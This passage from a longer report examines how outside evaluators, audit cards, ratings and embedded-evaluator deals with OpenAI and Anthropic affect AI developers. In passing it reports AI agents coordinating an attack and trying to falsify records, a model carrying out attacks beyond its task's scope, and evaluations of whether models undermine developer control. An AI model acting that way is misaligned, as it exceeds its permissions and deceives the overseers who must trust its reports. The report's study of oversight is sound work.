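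Both sides have a point. METR published a detailed account of OpenAI's agents coordinating an attack and trying to falsify records, so OpenAI did not control the investigation tightly enough to make the report flattering. But METR could investigate only the questions OpenAI had agreed to, within dates OpenAI set, and a report can be accurate on every permitted question while leaving out the ones that would embarrass the company most. The employees had complained about the safeguards and the executives' decisions, which were both outside METR's remit.

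Government evaluators face a similar problem. AISI has described its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary collaboration, which suggests that either company could withdraw. It still published the unflattering result on Astra less than a month after the model came out, which is good evidence that dependence on a developer doesn't always keep an evaluator quiet. But the public can't see what an evaluator softened or withheld, so readers can't tell from published criticism alone how often dependence affects what evaluators report.

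Informal auditors can criticise the terms of an evaluation if the evaluators disclose them. The LessWrong commenters had no access to OpenAI, but they could criticise the scope, the redaction rights and the reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol because METR had described all three.

### Audit cards

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose making such disclosure routine. An audit card would accompany an evaluation, either as a separate document or as part of the system card, and would cover six subjects:

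- who the evaluators are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and when the result will go out of date
- how they did it
- what access and resources they had, such as whether the safeguards were on and how much time and computing power they could use
- how they were chosen and paid, which Staufer and colleagues call integrity
- whether anyone independent reviewed the work, and how readers can report errors

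For each subject, the evaluators would justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. They could withhold sensitive details if they marked the redactions.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside organisations, on how much the evaluators disclosed. A report got 2 points for covering a subject comprehensively, 1 for covering it minimally and 0 for leaving it out. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity.

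The individual scores are worse than the averages suggest. Thirteen of the 20 reports got no points for access and 17 got none for integrity, and no report got full marks on either. Outside organisations did no better on integrity than developers. All seven of their reports in the sample, from METR, AISI and Apollo Research, scored zero. These scores measure only what a report discloses, so a zero means that readers couldn't tell whether anyone had a conflict of interest, not that someone did.

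METR's 2026 report would do much better. It names the investigators, lists the data they had and lacked, and explains who paid for what. Under integrity, Staufer and colleagues propose that an audit card state how the evaluators were chosen and paid. But METR took no payment, and the main constraints on its work were the agreed questions, OpenAI's right to redact and METR's hope of future access. An audit card should therefore also state who set the questions, who could change or block publication, and whether the evaluator expects to need the developer's cooperation again.

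An audit card would help readers decide how much weight to give an outside result, though it wouldn't give them access to the model or the transcripts, and they would have to trust it as they trust a system card. An independent evaluator's finding of no serious problems is strong evidence if the evaluator had two months, a model without safeguards and the right to publish anything, but it is worth very little if the evaluator had two days with the public version and the developer approved the text.

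## Whether outside criticism changes what developers do

Even when outsiders find a real fault and readers believe them, the developer may not act on it. If the developer does make a change, it is hard to tell whether criticism caused it, because companies seldom explain their changes and may have planned them before anyone complained. A company could respond by publishing a report it had left out, correcting or expanding one, changing how it tests and protects its models, or delaying a release. Publishing a report that staff have already written takes little effort, whereas delaying a release can lose customers to a competitor. Criticism could therefore often lead companies to publish documents and still have almost no effect on releases.

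### What happened after Gender Shades

The clearest evidence that public criticism can improve an AI product is several years old and concerns face analysis. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which tested how well products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ could tell men from women in photographs. All three products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test that August with the same photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), they compared the three companies with Amazon and Kairos, which sold similar products but were not named in *Gender Shades*.

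| Company | Named in Gender Shades | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The named companies' overall error rates also fell, by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points. In 2018, Amazon and Kairos made about as many errors on darker-skinned women as the named companies had made a year earlier. This suggests that being named mattered, but nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may also have improved from even higher error rates. The named companies may also have worked mainly on the kind of portrait they expected in a second test. Still, it is unlikely that all three made such large improvements in the same year for unrelated reasons.

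Buolamwini and Gebru could test the products themselves, so the companies couldn't dismiss their figures as a misreading of a document. Because outsiders could also repeat the test, companies could expect credit for fixing the problem and more bad publicity for doing nothing. Readers of a system card can rarely run such a test or repeat it. They also tend to criticise things that are harder to fix than an error rate, such as the reasoning that connects a virology score to a release decision.

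### Reports that appeared or grew after complaints

Complaints may have sped up Google's reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google had already said it would publish one. Criticism more likely prompted OpenAI to publish its whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2025 that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its full policy, and that it did so only after media reports revealed highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses. The journalists had found something specific and embarrassing, and OpenAI could respond by publishing a document it already had.

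Recommendations not tied to a scandal seem to have achieved less. In the same edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute urged Meta and three other companies to publish their whistleblowing policies in full. It also asked Z.ai to publish the safety framework it had promised at Seoul, and DeepSeek to develop one. A year later, the institute found no published framework at Z.ai or DeepSeek, and Meta was still publishing only a summary of its policy.

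Direct contact may work better, since scores on Stanford's transparency index rose after companies saw their draft scores. Part of the rise presumably came from correcting the researchers' mistakes, but some companies were evidently willing to release more information once somebody asked for it and was about to publish a score.

A system card correction that credited an outside reader would be more direct evidence, but the disputes over o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5.3-Codex don't seem to have led to one. OpenAI promised to clarify its framework, but the clarification had not appeared by September. A company has little to gain from announcing that an outsider found its mistake, so outsiders may prompt some corrections without getting credit.

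### Anthropic's change of mind about a threshold

The best-documented recent case of a developer changing a safety conclusion after outside scrutiny involves METR, which had far more access than an informal auditor. Anthropic's framework includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

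Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that five days later Anthropic told prospective investors it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The claim therefore doesn't contradict the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, where Anthropic had written the day before it told investors this that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

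METR probably hastened a judgement that Anthropic was already close to making. An earlier version of Anthropic's prospectus had already warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. On the day METR published its review, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also said that the company would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave its lawyers their own reasons to prefer a cautious statement. But Anthropic had to read METR's draft before publication to redact it, so METR could have influenced the company before the public saw anything.

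METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Someone with only the public documents would have had much more trouble reaching that conclusion. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are also consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace, an explanation that the unreleased models rule out.

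### Two delays

In late September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it told users about its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off in which a model that stops whenever it lacks clear permission can also give up too easily on difficult work.

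OpenAI announced this on the day AISI published its finding that the earlier GPT-6 Astra had carried out attacks outside the scope of its task. The two concerns are very similar, but AISI's publication came too late to have caused the decision. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before that model's release, so OpenAI may have known of the result for weeks. OpenAI may also have found the same fault in its own tests. Jain mentioned only the company's own standards. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had an obvious reason to worry about models that exceed their authority, whether or not anyone had read its system cards.

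On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first stage of building a model, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, and that Amodei said no safety or security incident had triggered the delay. He also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until Anthropic got better at detecting misuse.

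Anthropic disclosed the pretraining delay in its prospectus on 26 October, so METR's November publications can't have caused it. The company could have been responding to years of criticism, or to what METR was finding inside the company, but it doesn't credit either. Neither this delay nor OpenAI's is good evidence that outside readers can get a release postponed.

### The same seven companies a year apart

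The Future of Life Institute's grades offer another possible test. If public grading pushes companies to improve, their scores should rise between editions, and most of them did:

| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
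| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |

The average rose only from 1.40 to 1.47. The six developers other than xAI gained an average of 0.18 points, less than the difference between a C and a C+.

Differences this small could easily come from the grading. The institute raised the number of indicators from 33 to 37, and reviewers chose their own weights for them in both years. Only four of the six reviewers from 2025 returned in 2026, and three new ones joined them. If the new reviewers were slightly more generous than the two who left, most of the companies could have scored higher without changing anything.

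The institute graded all seven companies in 2025, so there is also no comparison group to show how they would have changed without grades. Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which joined the index later, can't serve as one because they have no Summer 2025 score to measure a change from. During the same year, companies also prepared for new American and European laws, which gave them a separate reason to write fuller safety frameworks.

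The grades for those frameworks rose even though an important promise in them got weaker. Anthropic went from a C to a B-, OpenAI from a C to a C+, Google DeepMind from a D+ to a C, and Meta from a D+ to a C-. Yet the institute says all four weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached a danger line. The reviewers presumably gave credit for more detail elsewhere, so a company could have raised its grade by writing more while staying free to continue when its models became dangerous.

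The institute could learn more by asking one group of reviewers to grade the evidence from both years against the same indicators, in random order and with the dates removed. This would show whether there was any improvement, though not whether the grades caused it.

### Whether companies pay for being candid

If disclosing more attracts more criticism, companies could learn to disclose less. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relied on OpenAI's own admissions, while the inquiry into Google's Deep Think stalled. A company lawyer who compared the two cases might well advise disclosing less.

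OpenAI came close to making this complaint when it responded to California's lawsuit by saying the state was singling it out. But it didn't say it would publish less, and on the day of the lawsuit it announced new outside assessments. Fear of criticism could also explain why far fewer companies took part in Stanford's transparency index in 2025, but so could the work involved or a loss of interest.

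Companies also give other reasons for secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. Anthropic let METR publish its alarming conclusions, so it probably wasn't just trying to avoid criticism.

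Some critics think alarming disclosures help a company more than they harm it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this charge about Anthropic's training delay, which Amodei publicised eleven days after the company's shares began trading. The essay points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original start date or the new one, and that the company alone decides when the delay ends. Anthropic had described the same delay to investors as a risk. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. The essay accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

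The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam argues that regulations only companies with large legal teams can afford to follow would let established developers write the rules and keep others out. That would give those developers a commercial reason to sound alarmed in public, even if they were sincere.

The charge that safety disclosures are publicity is much more plausible for some disclosures than for others. A warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises its capability, but an admission that internal monitoring is inadequate, like the one OpenAI made, does not. Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview include both kinds of information. The model turned flaws in a version of the Firefox browser without some of its defences into working attacks 72% of the time, but only 4.4% of the time once Anthropic removed two flaws that Firefox's developers had already fixed. Anthropic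 could have left out the second figure if it had only wanted to impress people.

A company can therefore benefit from being candid about its model's power but be hurt by being candid about its own failures. This is a problem for outside checking, because auditors most need to know about the failures.

Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in it. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that recruits may name a practice partly to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false impression of what matters to candidates. Amodei also has an incentive to believe that his company improves the others. If he is right, though, critics who never persuade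 an executive may still influence companies by changing where researchers want to work.

### From outside readers to evaluators inside the companies

Informal scrutiny could delay formal audits, because a government that sees academics, journalists and rating groups examining AI companies may decide that the industry already has enough oversight. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, is voluntary. But informal scrutiny hasn't stopped Illinois from writing an audit requirement into law.

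Outside scrutiny has also supplied arguments for audits. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It calls for evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. Critics who read only system cards had already complained about OpenAI's internal safeguards, but the problem became hard to ignore only after the attack and METR's account of it.

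On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged to let such evaluators into Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise for his company. Within a week, more than a hundred researchers and other practitioners had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also wanted each company to admit several organisations and let them publish their disagreements.

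The companies at first wanted more control than this. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that as late as 5 October both were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic had become more open in its talks with some evaluators. Reuters published its story the following week, so the coverage can't have caused this change. The reporters' questions might have, but the evaluators' bargaining and the open letter are at least as likely causes. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

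Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explains that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ a good deal:

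| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and employees OpenAI has approved |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice |
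| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, newer evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrowly defined work and need the company's approval to publish.

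OpenAI's programme drew immediate criticism because Altman had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an unapproved employee who contacts them. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack until the company fired him, thinks OpenAI is quietly walking back the promise.

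OpenAI's reasons for acting are unclear too. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes the programme to political pressure, while OpenAI says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything, and notes that OpenAI cited the accord but not Altman's pledge. California's lawsuit didn't cause the agreements, because the state filed it on the day of the announcement, three days after the date on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. But OpenAI had known since September that the state was investigating it, and may have wanted to show that it was already improving.

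The programme may also fall short of the evaluators' own conditions. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

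These arrangements are too new to show whether they change what the companies do. METR's November finding that Anthropic was speeding up came from a separate project that began well before the September pledges. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, and Apollo's will run until about March 2027 if it started on time. Both companies still choose who reviews them.
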